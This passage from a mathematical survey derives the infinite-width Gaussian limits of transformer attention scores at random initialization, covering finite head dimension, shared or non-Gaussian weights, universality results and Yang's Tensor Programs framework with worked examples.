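| p_11 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| p_12 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| p_21 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.5 |
| p_22 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

Every score has variance 1, since K_ii K_jj = 1. The scores p_11 and p_12 share a query but have different keys, so their covariance is K_11 K_12 = 0.5. The scores p_11 and p_22 have different queries and different keys, so their covariance is K_12 K_12 = 0.25.

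The attention weights of token 1 depend only on p_11 − p_12, whose variance is 1 + 1 − 2 × 0.5 = 1. The larger of its two weights exceeds 0.88 when this difference is above 2 or below −2, which happens in about 4.6% of random draws. For tokens at right angles, K_12 = 0, so the scores are independent, the variance is 2 and the proportion rises to about 16%. At K_12 = 0.9 the proportion falls below one in 100,000. A randomly initialized head therefore rarely gives one of two very similar tokens much more weight than the other, however wide the head is.

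The two tokens also tend to distribute their attention similarly. The covariance between p_11 − p_12 and p_21 − p_22 is 0.5 − 0.25 − 0.25 + 0.5 = 0.5, and both differences have variance 1, so their correlation is 0.5, the same as the similarity between the tokens. In general, the correlation between such differences for tokens i and i′ is K_ii′ / √(K_ii K_i′i′) for any two keys.

The simulations of Sakai and colleagues confirm the shape and variance of a single score but do not test these covariances. They used four tokens with K_ii close to 1 and K_ij = 0 for different tokens, so all sixteen scores of a head are independent standard Gaussians in the limit. Their histogram of 50,000 draws shows only p_11, which agrees with the limit. The covariance formula therefore relies on the derivation, which is exact given the tokens.

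### How close a real head comes to the limit

From here on, let the head dimension d_h differ from the width n, as it does in practice. The same proof works with d_h terms in the sum, provided that both n and d_h grow. The token similarities converge as n grows, and the sum becomes Gaussian as d_h grows.

Reversing the sign of W^Q reverses the sign of every score but leaves the distribution of W^Q unchanged. The distribution of the scores is therefore symmetric about zero, and all its odd moments are zero. The fourth moment is the lowest that can show a departure from the Gaussian shape. The usual measure of this departure is the excess kurtosis, the fourth moment divided by the squared variance, minus 3. A Gaussian has excess kurtosis 0, and a positive value usually means that extreme values are more common than under a Gaussian.

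Fix the tokens, and let v be the variance of one product q_iα k_jα. As in the third-moment bound, the product has fourth moment 9v². Raising a sum of d_h independent products to the fourth power gives d_h terms with expectation 9v² and 3 d_h (d_h − 1) terms with expectation v², and all others average to zero. Dividing by d_h² gives

E[p_ij⁴ | x] = (9 d_h + 3 d_h (d_h − 1)) v² / d_h² = (3 + 6/d_h) v².

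The excess kurtosis of one score is therefore exactly 6/d_h. It is about 0.094 at head dimension 64, as in the original transformer, and about 0.047 at 128, as in GPT-3. At head dimension 64, about 0.33% of scores lie more than three standard deviations from zero, compared with 0.27% for a Gaussian.

The same result follows from conditioning on the query. Given q_i, the score is exactly Gaussian, with variance proportional to |q_i|²/d_h. Because |q_i|²/d_h is an average of d_h squared coordinates, it fluctuates less as the head dimension grows. At finite d_h, a score is a scale mixture of Gaussians. Two scores that share a query also share this random scale, so they remain slightly dependent even when they are uncorrelated. For orthogonal tokens, the squares of p_11 and p_12 have correlation 1/(d_h + 3), or about 0.015 at head dimension 64.

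None of these numbers depends on the width n. GPT-3 has width 12,288, but each of its scores sums only 128 products. Widening a model by adding heads of the same size leaves the excess kurtosis given the tokens unchanged, so the scores do not converge to Gaussians. In additional simulations, Sakai and colleagues kept the head dimension at 64 while increasing the width from 64 to 1,024 and the number of heads from 1 to 16. The layer's outputs followed the theoretical limit closely. This is consistent with an excess kurtosis of 0.094 being too small to matter much, but the agreement is an approximation at fixed head dimension, which the limit theorem does not cover.

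Width does affect the token similarities. Agazzi, Mosig García and Trevisan (2026), in *Quantitative Gaussian-Process limits of Tensor Programs*, bound the typical distance between K̂_ij and K_ij by a constant times the sum of 1/√m over the widths m of the layers involved. They assume that the network's nonlinear functions have bounded slope, and they don't specify the constant. For a sense of scale, suppose the coordinates of two tokens are n independent pairs of standard Gaussians with correlation 0.5. Then K̂_12 has mean 0.5 and standard deviation √(1.25/n), which is about 0.05 at width 512 and 0.01 at width 12,288.

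When the tokens are random, these fluctuations make the variance of a score random and add to its kurtosis. In the simulation behind the histogram of Sakai and colleagues, head dimension and width are both 256, so 6/d_h is only 0.02. But each token is a random matrix times a random vector, so its squared length varies noticeably between draws. This variation raises the excess kurtosis of p_11 to about 0.22. Layer normalization removes the effect by rescaling each token to a fixed length. In Giorlandino and Goldt's form, it sets K̂_ii to 1 at every width, so the excess kurtosis is 6/d_h even for random tokens.

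### Why scores become independent of single coordinates

The limit of an attention layer's output depends on how the scores vary together with the network's other vectors. Sakai and colleagues define the limiting scores as independent of the limits of all these vectors' coordinates, even though the scores are computed from the queries and keys, and from the same tokens as the values.

As width grows, the scores become independent of the tokens and values. The tokens affect the scores' distribution only through K̂. Given the tokens, the scores are scaled sums of independent terms, and their conditional distribution approaches the Gaussian with covariance σ_Q² σ_K² K_ii′ K_jj′. This limit is the same for every typical draw of the tokens, so in a wide network the tokens give almost no information about the scores. The values add no further information, because W^V is independent of W^Q and W^K.

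In symbols, let g be a bounded continuous function of the scores and f a bounded function of the tokens and values. Given the tokens, f and g are independent, so

E[f g] = E[ E[f | x] E[g | x] ].

As the network widens, E[g | x] converges to a constant, the expectation of g under the limiting Gaussian. The right-hand side therefore approaches the product of E[f] and that constant, as independence requires. The argument does not restrict f to a few coordinates, so it holds even if f depends on every coordinate of the tokens and values.

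Queries and keys require a different argument, because together they determine the scores completely. But each coordinate α contributes only one of the d_h terms in the score p_ij, namely q_iα k_jα / √d_h. Removing that term changes the score by an amount that vanishes as d_h grows, and the remaining sum is independent of coordinate α given the tokens. The same holds for any fixed number of coordinates.

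The remaining dependence is small at ordinary head dimensions. The correlation between a score and one of the products summed to form it is 1/√d_h, which is 0.125 at head dimension 64. If one coordinate of the query is three standard deviations from zero, the variance of the score rises by a factor of (63 + 9)/64, or 1.125.

### What happens if queries and keys share a matrix

The proof uses the independence of W^Q and W^K in its first step, where it gives each product q_iα k_jα mean zero. Suppose instead that both matrices equal a single matrix W with variance constant σ². Each key is then identical to the query of the same token. The score of a token with itself becomes

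p_ii = |q_i|² / √d_h = √d_h · (|q_i|² / d_h).

The factor in brackets converges to σ² K_ii, so the score grows like √d_h and has no finite limit. The same happens to every score between tokens with nonzero similarity. Given the tokens, p_ij has mean √d_h σ² K̂_ij, which tends to +∞ if K_ij is positive and −∞ if it is negative.

The table below gives the means for the two tokens of the earlier example when σ = 1. The last column gives token 1's attention weight on itself when the gap between its two scores equals the gap's mean.

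| Head dimension | Mean of p_11 | Mean of p_12 | Weight of token 1 on itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 4 | 2 | 0.88 |
| 64 | 8 | 4 | 0.982 |
| 256 | 16 | 8 | 0.9997 |

All these means are zero when the matrices are independent, so neither token has an advantage. With a shared matrix, the attention weights converge to a trivial limit in which token 1 attends only to itself. In a longer text, each token attends in the limit to the token with which it has the largest K_ij. This is usually the token itself, but another token can have a larger K_ij if its vector is longer and points in a similar direction.

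Only the means diverge. The expectation of a product of four jointly Gaussian variables with mean zero is a sum over the three ways of pairing them. When the matrices are independent, only the pairing of query with query and key with key is nonzero. With a shared matrix all three can be nonzero. One of them gives the product of the means, and the other two give the covariance of the scores around their means:

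σ⁴ (K̂_ii′ K̂_jj′ + K̂_ij′ K̂_ji′).

Given the tokens, these deviations from the mean still become jointly Gaussian. In the example, the gap p_11 − p_12 has standard deviation √1.25 ≈ 1.12 at every head dimension, while its mean grows without bound as the head dimension increases. Hron and colleagues consider shared matrices only for scores divided by d_h, which converge to the constants σ² K_ij.

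The theorem of Sakai and colleagues excludes this case by requiring the two matrices within one dot product to be different. It allows different scores to use the same matrix, even in opposite roles. If a second head uses the first head's key matrix for its queries and the first head's query matrix for its keys, its score p_ij equals the first head's p_ji. The limit is still jointly Gaussian, but the two heads are no longer independent. The covariance between p_ij in the first head and p_i′j′ in the second is σ_Q² σ_K² K_ij′ K_ji′.

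Partial dependence between the matrices causes the same divergence more slowly. If matching entries of W^Q and W^K have correlation ρ, each product q_iα k_jα has mean ρ σ_Q σ_K K̂_ij. The score then has mean √d_h ρ σ_Q σ_K K̂_ij, which diverges for any fixed nonzero ρ. If ρ shrinks like c/√d_h for a constant c, the scores converge to Gaussians with the usual covariance and mean c σ_Q σ_K K_ij. At head dimension 64, a correlation of 0.125 between matching entries raises the mean score of a token with itself by one standard deviation.

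## Which weights and inputs the theorem allows

Sakai and colleagues prove that the scores have a Gaussian limit when the weights are independent Gaussians and the tokens have bounded coordinates. Many networks start from non-Gaussian weights. Golikov and Yang (2022) point out in *Non-Gaussian Tensor Programs* that some practitioners prefer uniform weights because a Gaussian occasionally produces very large ones. The limit requires neither Gaussian weights nor bounded coordinates. It holds if the weights are 1/√n times independent draws from one fixed distribution with mean zero and finite variance, and the token similarities K̂_ij converge.

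### Where the published proof uses its assumptions

The proof needs only the independence, means and variances of the weights to find the variance of X_α and the expectation of X_α² X_β². It needs higher moments to bound E[X_α⁴]. In the expansion Sakai and colleagues use for this bound, each term contains a product of eight weights and eight token coordinates. When four weights coincide, their expected product is the fourth moment of a weight, which is 3σ⁴/n² for a Gaussian. The expected product of the coordinates is at most their largest eighth moment.

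The similarities K̂_ij converge with probability one, but the conditions of the exchangeable central limit theorem concern expectations, so the proof again requires uniform integrability. For this, it needs a bound on a moment of K̂_ij − K_ij of order slightly above four, and therefore on moments of the coordinates of order slightly above eight. Bounded coordinates satisfy all these requirements. Sakai and colleagues remark that their theorem holds without boundedness, which they assume to simplify the proof.

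### A proof that conditions on the tokens

Given the tokens, the terms X_1, …, X_n are independent and identically distributed, with mean zero and variance V̂. The ordinary central limit theorem, in Lindeberg's version for terms whose distribution changes with n, then requires only that

V̂ → σ∗² and E[X_1² 1{|X_1| > ε√n} | x] → 0 for every ε > 0,

where 1{·} equals 1 if the condition in braces holds and 0 otherwise. Both limits may be in probability. The first follows from the convergence of K̂_ij, and the second means that very large terms carry a negligible share of the variance. Together they give

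E[exp(iuS) | x] → exp(−u²σ∗²/2)

for every number u. The left-hand side never exceeds 1 in absolute value, so its average over the tokens converges too, and S has the Gaussian limit. This last step does the work of uniform integrability without using any moments of the tokens.

Suppose the coordinates of token 1 are independent draws from Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, which has variance 3 and an infinite fourth moment, and the weights are Gaussian with σ_Q = σ_K = 1. Given the token, p_11 has variance K̂_11². The expectation of K̂_11² is infinite, so p_11 has infinite variance at every width. But as the width grows, K̂_11 converges to 3 by the law of large numbers, and p_11 converges in distribution to a Gaussian with variance 9. The exchangeable theorem does not cover this case because it assumes terms with finite variance.

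### Non-Gaussian weights and concentrated tokens

Now write each entry of W^Q as σ_Q ω/√n, where the variables ω are independent with mean 0, variance 1 and fourth moment μ_4. This moment is 3 for a Gaussian, 1.8 for a uniform distribution and 1 for a random sign. Expanding the fourth power of a query coordinate leaves only terms in which the weights match in pairs or all four coincide:

E[q_iα⁴ | x] = 3σ_Q⁴ K̂_ii² + (μ_4 − 3) σ_Q⁴ (x_i1⁴ + … + x_in⁴)/n².

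The second term corrects for non-Gaussian weights. If every coordinate of the token is 1 or −1, the sum of fourth powers is n and the correction shrinks like 1/n. With uniform weights, σ_Q = 1 and width 512, the correction lowers the fourth moment from 3 to 2.998. More generally, the correction goes to zero whenever the largest squared coordinate's share of the token's squared length goes to zero.

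A one-hot token, with a single nonzero coordinate, is the opposite extreme. If that coordinate is √n, then K̂_ii = 1 as before, but the sum of fourth powers is n² and the correction is (μ_4 − 3)σ_Q⁴ at every width. Each query coordinate is then σ_Q ω, which involves only one weight, so no averaging makes it Gaussian.

Random signs show what this does to attention. Let all entries of W^Q, W^K and W^V be ±1/√n, and let token i be one-hot with length √n. Its query, key and value coordinates are all ±1, however wide the layer is. The score between two such tokens is

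p_ij = (1/√n) (±1 ± 1 … ± 1),

with n independent signs, so it converges to a standard Gaussian. At n = 64 it takes 65 possible values, spaced 0.25 apart. Its excess kurtosis is −2/n, compared with 6/n for Gaussian weights.

The joint limit also holds. For two one-hot tokens that are nonzero in different positions, each coordinate α contributes four signs, one to each of the four scores. The product of these signs is always 1, so any three determine the fourth. But the signs are uncorrelated, so the four limiting scores are independent Gaussians.

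The values have no such second sum. If token 1 has attention weights A and 1 − A, each coordinate of the head's output o_1 is 1, −1, 2A − 1 or 1 − 2A. These coordinates are not Gaussian even given the scores, and a Gaussian appears only when the output matrix sums over many of them. A limit theorem for scores therefore holds for more kinds of weights and tokens than a limit theorem for the coordinates of values.

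For scores, the shape of the token never matters when μ_4 is finite. The sum of fourth powers is at most the square of the sum of squares, so E[q_iα⁴ | x] is at most max(3, μ_4) σ_Q⁴ K̂_ii². The same bound holds for keys. The conditional fourth moment of X_1 therefore stays bounded, and Lindeberg's condition follows from

E[X_1² 1{|X_1| > ε√n} | x] ≤ E[X_1⁴ | x]/(ε²n).

The limit holds for any fixed distribution of ω with finite variance, even if its fourth moment is infinite. To prove this, one can split ω into a bounded part and a remainder with small variance, both with mean zero. The bounded part has a finite fourth moment, so it produces Gaussian scores in the limit. The remainder changes each score by an amount whose variance is small at every width. Letting the remainder's variance go to zero then proves the limit for ω itself.

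### Exchanging weights one at a time

Results of this kind, in which only the mean and variance of the weights affect the limit, go by the name of universality. Lindeberg's method proves them by exchanging random variables for Gaussians one at a time. Fix the tokens, and let Y_α be a Gaussian with the same mean and variance as X_α. Let R be the sum of the other terms at a given step, divided by √n. For a test function F whose third derivative is at most M in absolute value, Taylor's formula gives

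F(R + X_α/√n) = F(R) + F′(R) X_α/√n + F″(R) X_α²/(2n) + remainder,

where the remainder is at most M|X_α|³/(6n^(3/2)). Because R is independent of X_α and Y_α, the first three terms have the same expectation for both. One exchange therefore costs at most a constant times n^(−3/2) if the third moments are bounded, and all n exchanges cost at most a constant times 1/√n. The sum at the end is exactly Gaussian.

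One can also exchange a whole weight matrix. Balasubramanian and Ross (2025), in *Finite-Dimensional Gaussian Approximation for Deep Neural Networks*, bound the effect of this on a layer with a fixed number of outputs. For an input h with m coordinates, the bound is proportional to

(|h_1|³ + … + |h_m|³)/m^(3/2).

It shrinks like 1/√m for spread-out inputs but equals 1 for a one-hot input of length √m, in line with the fourth-moment calculation.

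In a deep network the exchange is harder, because changing one layer's weights affects every unit of the next. A direct application of Lindeberg's method gives an error that grows with the cube of the next layer's width. This error vanishes only if each layer is much wider than the sixth power of the next layer's width. Giovagnini, Kotitsas and Romito (2026), in *Universality in Deep Neural Networks*, avoid this by exchanging the layers' weights from the output backwards. When they reach a hidden layer, all later weights are already Gaussian, and averaging over them makes the output depend only weakly and smoothly on each unit. With Gaussian biases, three bounded derivatives of the nonlinearity and a nondegenerate limit, they bound the error at one input by a constant times the sum of 1/√m over the hidden widths m. The hidden weights need only a finite third moment, but the first layer's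 weights must be Gaussian, because each unit there sums over a fixed number of inputs and its distribution therefore still depends on the weights' distribution.

Celli (2026), in *Wide neural networks with general weights*, uses Stein's method to obtain errors of order 1/√n. The method measures how far a distribution is from satisfying an identity that characterizes the Gaussian. The nonlinearity may be any function of bounded slope, and the weights need enough finite moments. Treating several inputs at once requires further conditions on the nonlinearity and the limiting covariance. Because the constants are explicit, the depth can also grow with n, up to order (log n)^(1/3).

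### Which of these results cover attention

These three papers treat only fully connected networks. Golikov and Yang extend the master theorem itself, and with it every architecture that a tensor program can express. The proof for Gaussian weights relies on the fact that a Gaussian matrix stays Gaussian after one conditions on its products with given vectors. Other matrices do not have this property, so Golikov and Yang connect a Gaussian matrix Ã to a non-Gaussian matrix A by

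A(t) = Ã cos(πt/2) + A sin(πt/2), 0 ≤ t ≤ 1.

The variance of each entry stays the same along this path, and each entry is uncorrelated with its own rate of change. The leading terms in the change of the program's averages therefore cancel, and the averages at the two ends of the path differ by an amount of order 1/√n. The weights must be independent with mean zero, variance 1/n and kth moments of order at most n^(−k/2) for every k. The main theorem also assumes infinitely differentiable nonlinearities whose derivatives grow at most polynomially. A second version allows nonlinearities of bounded slope, such as max(0, u).

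Golikov and Yang conclude that the distribution matters only through its mean and variance for matrices with two growing dimensions, which include query, key and value matrices. (The paper's abstract states the two cases the wrong way round.) For input weights, output weights and biases, the full distribution can matter. Their example is the network

f(ξ) = (1/n) (U_1 φ(U_1 ξ) + … + U_n φ(U_n ξ)),

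where φ(u) = u for |u| ≤ 1/2 and 0 otherwise. If the U_α are random signs, f(1) is zero at every width. If they are standard Gaussians, f(1) converges to about 0.03.

The averages in this theorem are sums divided by n, and they have constant limits when the program's initial scalars do. The theorem therefore covers attention with 1/n scaling but not the random scores of standard attention. It still helps with those scores when earlier layers without standard attention produce the tokens from non-Gaussian weights. In that case it implies that K̂_ij converges, and the conditional proof then shows that the scores are Gaussian in the limit.

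| Result | Weights | Attention |
|---|---|---|
| Sakai and colleagues | Independent Gaussian | Yes, with 1/√n scaling |
| Golikov and Yang | Independent, all moments finite | Yes, with 1/n scaling |
| Agazzi and colleagues | Independent Gaussian | Through an extension for attention-type layers |
| *Beyond IID weights* | Sparse or low-rank | No |
| Balasubramanian and Ross | Independent, moments slightly above the fourth | No |
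| Giovagnini and colleagues | Independent, third moment finite, first layer Gaussian | No |
| Celli | Independent, sufficiently many moments | No |

Recent work on attention often keeps the Gaussian assumption. For example, *Gaussian Process Limit Reveals Structural Benefits of Graph Transformers* (Ayday, Yang and Ghoshdastidar, 2026) derives limits for attention on graphs, using independent Gaussian weights and infinitely many heads.

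### Sparse and low-rank weights

The conditional proof shows when sparsity affects the scores, which *Beyond IID weights*, by Nait Saada, Naderi and Tanner, does not address. Let ω be ±√m with total probability 1/m and 0 otherwise, so that one weight in m is nonzero and the variance is 1. For fixed m, the scores become Gaussian as before. If m grows with the head dimension d_h, the scores of one-hot tokens may not. For these tokens, a product q_iα k_jα is nonzero with probability 1/m², so a score has d_h/m² nonzero terms on average. At m = √d_h this average is 1, and the score converges to a difference of two Poisson variables. With a head dimension of 64, one weight in eight is then nonzero, and nearly half of all draws give a score of exactly zero. The scores of spread-out tokens still become Gaussian at large width, because every query coordinate sums many nonzero weights.

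For a low-rank example, let W^Q = σ_Q UV, where V has r rows, U has r columns, and all entries are independent Gaussians with variance 1/n in V and 1/r in U. The coordinates of a query now share the random vector Vx_i, so the terms X_α are independent only given the tokens and V. The conditional variance of a score is proportional to |Vx_i|²/r, which has a relative standard deviation of √(2/r). If r grows with the width, this variation disappears and the limit is Gaussian. If r stays fixed, the limit is a scale mixture of Gaussians with excess kurtosis 6/r, or 0.75 at rank 8.

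### Weights with infinite variance

If the terms of a sum do not have finite variance, dividing the sum by √n no longer gives a Gaussian limit. Suppose ω follows a symmetric stable law with index a between 0 and 2, so that the probability of |ω| > t shrinks like t^(−a). The sum of n independent copies of ω has the same distribution as n^(1/a) ω. The Cauchy distribution is the case a = 1.

To keep the query coordinates stable in size, one must divide the weights by n^(1/a) instead of √n. Each query coordinate then has the distribution of ω times

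((|x_i1|^a + … + |x_in|^a)/n)^(1/a),

so K_ii no longer determines its scale. A score multiplies two such heavy-tailed variables, and the probability that a product exceeds t shrinks only like t^(−a) log t. The sum of d_h products has typical size (d_h log d_h)^(1/a), and dividing it by this number gives a stable limit with index a. In that limit, the largest single product still makes up a noticeable part of the score.

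The scores diverge with the usual divisor √d_h. For Cauchy weights and head dimension 64, their typical size is of order 64 × log 64 / 8 ≈ 33. With differences of that size, the softmax assigns almost all the attention to one token.

### Orthogonal matrices

Orthogonal initialization uses scaled random orthogonal matrices instead of matrices with independent entries. Let W^Q = σ_Q O_Q and W^K = σ_K O_K, where O_Q and O_K are drawn independently and uniformly from the n × n orthogonal matrices. Orthogonal matrices preserve length, so the squared length of each query is exactly σ_Q²|x_i|². Because of this constraint, the coordinates are dependent and cannot be extended to an infinite exchangeable sequence, so the 1958 theorem does not apply.

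A direct calculation still gives the same limit. The matrix O = O_Qᵀ O_K is also uniformly distributed, and

p_ij = (σ_Q σ_K/√n) x_i · O x_j = σ_Q σ_K √(K̂_ii K̂_jj) · √n u,

where u is one coordinate of a uniformly random unit vector in n dimensions. As n grows, √n u converges to a standard Gaussian. For all scores together, one can rotate the s tokens into the first s coordinates. The scores are then combinations of s² entries of √n O, which converge jointly to independent standard Gaussians. The limiting covariance is again σ_Q² σ_K² K_ii′ K_jj′.

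The departure from the Gaussian shape has the opposite sign. Given the tokens, the excess kurtosis of a score is −6/(n + 2), where independent Gaussian weights give 6/n. If the head dimension is smaller than the width and each matrix consists of d_h rows of a uniform orthogonal matrix, the excess kurtosis is

3n²(d_h + 2)/(d_h(n + 2)²) − 3.

At width 512 and head dimension 64 this is about 0.070, compared with 0.094 for independent Gaussian weights.

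Orthogonality alone does not guarantee the limit. A permutation matrix with independent random signs is orthogonal, but it maps a token with a single nonzero coordinate, of size √n, to another vector of the same form. If W^Q and W^K are independent uniform matrices of this kind, the query and key of two such tokens share their nonzero position with probability 1/n. The score is ±√n in that case and zero otherwise, so it has variance 1 at every width but converges to zero in distribution.

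## Tensor programs: computing a network's limit line by line

The Gaussian limit of the scores assumes that the token similarities K̂_ij converge. When earlier layers produce the tokens, this convergence needs a proof. Yang (2019), in *Tensor Programs I*, proved it for a large class of networks at once, so each architecture in the class doesn't need its own proof. The paper defines a small language, Netsor, for writing a network as a list of instructions, and gives rules for computing the infinite-width limit of each line.

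Part of the motivation was that some networks use the same weights more than once. The usual argument for deep networks holds one layer fixed and treats the next weight matrix as a fresh Gaussian matrix. A recurrent network reads a text one token at a time and applies the same matrix W at every step. Once the result of the first step is held fixed, the entries of W are no longer independent Gaussians at the second step. Netsor allows a program to use a matrix any number of times.

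### The Netsor language

A Netsor program starts with random matrices and random input vectors. Each later line makes a new vector in one of three ways:

- it multiplies an earlier vector by a matrix, g = Wh;
- it adds up multiples of earlier vectors, g = c_1 g_1 + … + c_k g_k;
- it applies a function to each coordinate, h = φ(g_1, …, g_k), so that h_α = φ(g_1α, …, g_kα) for every α.

The number of lines stays fixed as the width n grows. A loop over layers or tokens is shorthand for the lines written out in full.

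The program starts from the product Ux of the first weight matrix U and an input x, rather than from x itself, because x is not random and its dimension d stays fixed as the width grows. The coordinates of Ux are independent Gaussians, and for two inputs x and x′, matching coordinates of Ux and Ux′ have covariance σ_U² (x · x′)/d.

A program ends with one or more numbers of the form

f = (v · h)/√n,

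where v has independent Gaussian coordinates and appears nowhere else in the program. These numbers stay random in the limit, and no later line may use them.

### The limit of each line

As n grows, the coordinates of a vector g behave more and more like independent draws of a single random variable, written Z(g) here. The input vectors come with a joint Gaussian distribution, which fixes their limits. A linear combination or a coordinatewise function acts on the limits just as it acts on the coordinates, for example

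Z(h) = φ(Z(g_1), …, Z(g_k)).

A matrix product g = Wh has a Gaussian limit with mean zero, whatever the distribution of Z(h). It is jointly Gaussian with the limits of the input vectors and of all other products. If g′ = Wh′ uses the same matrix, then

Cov(Z(g), Z(g′)) = σ_W² E[Z(h) Z(h′)].

If g′ is an input vector or a product with a different matrix, the covariance is zero. Each expectation involves only earlier lines, so one can work through the program from top to bottom.

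### The master theorem

Let g_1, …, g_M be all the input vectors, products and linear combinations in a program. The master theorem states that, with probability one,

(1/n) Σ_α ψ(g_1α, …, g_Mα) → E[ψ(Z(g_1), …, Z(g_M))]

as n grows. The matrices must be independent of each other and of the input vectors, with independent Gaussian entries of mean zero and variance σ_W²/n. The function ψ and all functions φ in the program must satisfy

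|φ(x)| ≤ exp(C|x|^(2−ε) + c)

for some positive constants C, c and ε. This allows polynomials, exponentials and even functions with jumps. It rules out functions that grow like exp(x²), whose expectation under a Gaussian can be infinite. Yang assumes for simplicity that all dimensions equal n and removes this restriction in an appendix.

Taking ψ to be the product of two coordinates shows that (x_i · x_j)/n converges to K_ij for tokens that a program produces. It also shows that the program's outputs (v · h)/√n and (v · h′)/√n are jointly Gaussian in the limit, because their covariance given everything except v is σ_v² (h · h′)/n, which converges to a constant.

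### Two inputs through two layers

Take a network with two hidden layers, the nonlinearity φ(u) = max(0, u), known as ReLU, and no biases. Let the variance constants be 2 for both weight matrices and 1 for v. The two inputs satisfy (x · x)/d = (x′ · x′)/d = 1 and (x · x′)/d = 0.5. For two jointly Gaussian variables with mean zero, variance κ and correlation c, Yang lists the formula

E[φ(Z) φ(Z′)] = (κ/2π) (√(1 − c²) + (π − arccos c) c).

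It gives κ/2 when c = 1. The whole program then works out as follows.

| Line | Operation | Mean square | Mean product for the two inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| g_1 = Ux, g_1′ = Ux′ | Input vectors | 2 | 1 |
| h_1 = φ(g_1), h_1′ = φ(g_1′) | Function | 1 | 0.609 |
| g_2 = Wh_1, g_2′ = Wh_1′ | Matrix product | 2 | 1.218 |
| h_2 = φ(g_2), h_2′ = φ(g_2′) | Function | 1 | 0.684 |
| f = (v · h_2)/√n, f′ = (v · h_2′)/√n | Output | 1 | 0.684 |

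In the second line, c is 0.5 and the formula gives 0.609. Multiplying this by the variance constant 2 gives the matrix products a covariance of 1.218, and their correlation is again 0.609. For this correlation, the formula gives 0.684. The two outputs are therefore jointly Gaussian in the limit, each with variance 1, and their correlation is 0.684, so the correlation between the two inputs has increased at each layer.

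A third layer with the same W, g_3 = Wh_2, shows the effect of reusing a matrix. By the rule for products, g_2 and g_3 have covariance 2 E[Z(h_1) Z(h_2)]. Since g_1 is an input vector and g_2 a product, their limits are independent, and so are the limits of h_1 and h_2. The limits of h_1 and h_2 each have mean 1/√π, so the covariance is 2/π ≈ 0.64 and the correlation is 0.32. If the third layer used a new matrix, the covariance would be zero, but the variance of g_3 would still be 2.

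Yang tested the rules on a recurrent network of width 1,000 that processed two sentences of 7 and 9 words and output one number after each word. Over 100,000 random networks, the joint histogram of the final outputs for the two sentences matched the predicted Gaussian. The limit also depends on context. The words "lazy" and "dog" have dissimilar input vectors, but the outputs at these words were strongly correlated because nearly the same words came before them.

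### Why the rules hold

The proof rests on what the earlier products reveal about a Gaussian matrix. Suppose the program has computed g_2 = Wh_1 and next needs g_2′ = Wh_1′. Split the new vector into a multiple of the old one and a remainder r at right angles to it:

h_1′ = c h_1 + r, with c = (h_1 · h_1′)/(h_1 · h_1).

Multiplying by W gives

g_2′ = c g_2 + Wr.

The first term is already known. The second term, Wr, is new random noise, because a Gaussian matrix acts independently on orthogonal vectors and the program has only applied W to h_1, which is orthogonal to r. Given everything computed so far, the coordinates of Wr are independent Gaussians with variance σ_W² (r · r)/n.

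In the example, c converges to 0.609 and (r · r)/n to 1 − 0.609² = 0.629. The noise therefore has variance 2 × 0.629 = 1.258, and g_2′ has variance 0.609² × 2 + 1.258 = 2. Its covariance with g_2 is 0.609 × 2 = 1.218, as in the table.

If W has already multiplied several vectors, c h_1 is replaced by the projection of the new vector onto all of them. The new vector may depend on W, as in a recurrent network, but only through earlier products. Fixing those products therefore fixes the vector, and W remains Gaussian on the directions the program has not yet used.

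The theorem follows by induction over the lines. Given the earlier lines, the coordinates of the new product are independent, so by the law of large numbers an average of ψ over them is close to its expectation over the fresh noise. That expectation is an average of another function over the earlier lines, where the theorem already holds. ψ can have jumps because averaging over the Gaussian noise smooths them out.

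The smoothing fails if the remainder r is nonzero at every width but vanishes in the limit. Yang shows, as part of the induction, that this cannot happen in a basic Netsor program. If a vector is, in the limit, a linear combination of others that the same matrix has multiplied, then it is also such a combination at every large enough width.

### Transposed matrices

Netsor allows multiplication by W but not by its transpose Wᵀ. Backpropagation, the algorithm that computes a network's gradients, needs both, because it multiplies by W in the forward pass and by Wᵀ in the backward pass.

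Let W have variance constant 1, let h be a vector of random signs ±1 and compute g = Wh followed by t = Wᵀg. Coordinate α of t is

t_α = h_α (W_1α² + … + W_nα²) + products of different entries of W.

The sum of squares converges to 1, and the remaining terms add up to a standard Gaussian in the limit. So t_α is a random sign plus Gaussian noise. It has variance 2, and its correlation with h_α is 0.71. If Wᵀ were a new, independent matrix, the rules would give a Gaussian with variance 1 that is independent of h.

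Conditioning shows where the extra term comes from. After g = Wh, the known part of W is the matrix with entries g_α h_β/(h · h). Its transpose turns any vector y into a multiple of h, so that

Wᵀy = ((g · y)/(h · h)) h + noise.

Wherever g · y is of order n, the product Wᵀy remembers h, and its limit is Gaussian only if Z(h) is.

In ordinary backpropagation through a random network, this term often vanishes. For the output f = (v · φ(g))/√n, the vector that Wᵀ multiplies has coordinates v_α φ′(g_α), up to a common factor. The average of g_α v_α φ′(g_α) tends to zero because v is independent of g and has mean zero. We can then treat Wᵀ as independent of W. If the network instead sums the coordinates of φ(g) with equal weights, the term generally does not vanish. Training can also make it nonzero, since gradient steps make v depend on g. Yang left programs with transposes to later papers in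 the same series.

### Adding averages

Attention and layer normalization need one more instruction. Layer normalization subtracts from a vector the mean of its coordinates and divides by their standard deviation, so it uses numbers that depend on the whole vector. An extended language, Netsor⁺, allows a program to compute an average

θ = (1/n) Σ_α ψ(g_1α, …, g_kα)

and then use θ as a parameter in later functions, φ(g_1, …, g_k; θ). By the master theorem, θ converges to a constant θ°. In the limit one replaces θ by θ° and applies the same rules as before.

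This requires two further conditions. The first is that φ must depend continuously enough on the parameter at θ°. Functions that are pseudo-Lipschitz in all their arguments, meaning their slope grows at most polynomially, always qualify. For an example that fails, suppose φ(x; θ) is 1 if θx ≠ 0 and 0 otherwise, and θ = 1/n. The average of φ over the entries of a Gaussian vector is 1 at every width, but substituting the limit θ° = 0 gives 0.

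The second condition is that vectors multiplied by the same matrix must not become linearly dependent only in the limit. Programs in the basic language always satisfied this condition, but programs with parameters can violate it. For example, scaling a vector by θ = exp(−n) makes it vanish in the limit, although it is still linearly independent of the others at every finite width.

### An attention layer as a program

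Averages let us write one attention head with 1/n scaling as the following program. The head dimension again equals the width, and the three matrices are independent.

| Line | Operation | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| q_i = W^Q x_i | Matrix product | Gaussian, covariances σ_Q² K_ii′ |
| k_j = W^K x_j | Matrix product | Gaussian, covariances σ_K² K_jj′ |
| v_j = W^V x_j | Matrix product | Gaussian, covariances σ_V² K_jj′ |
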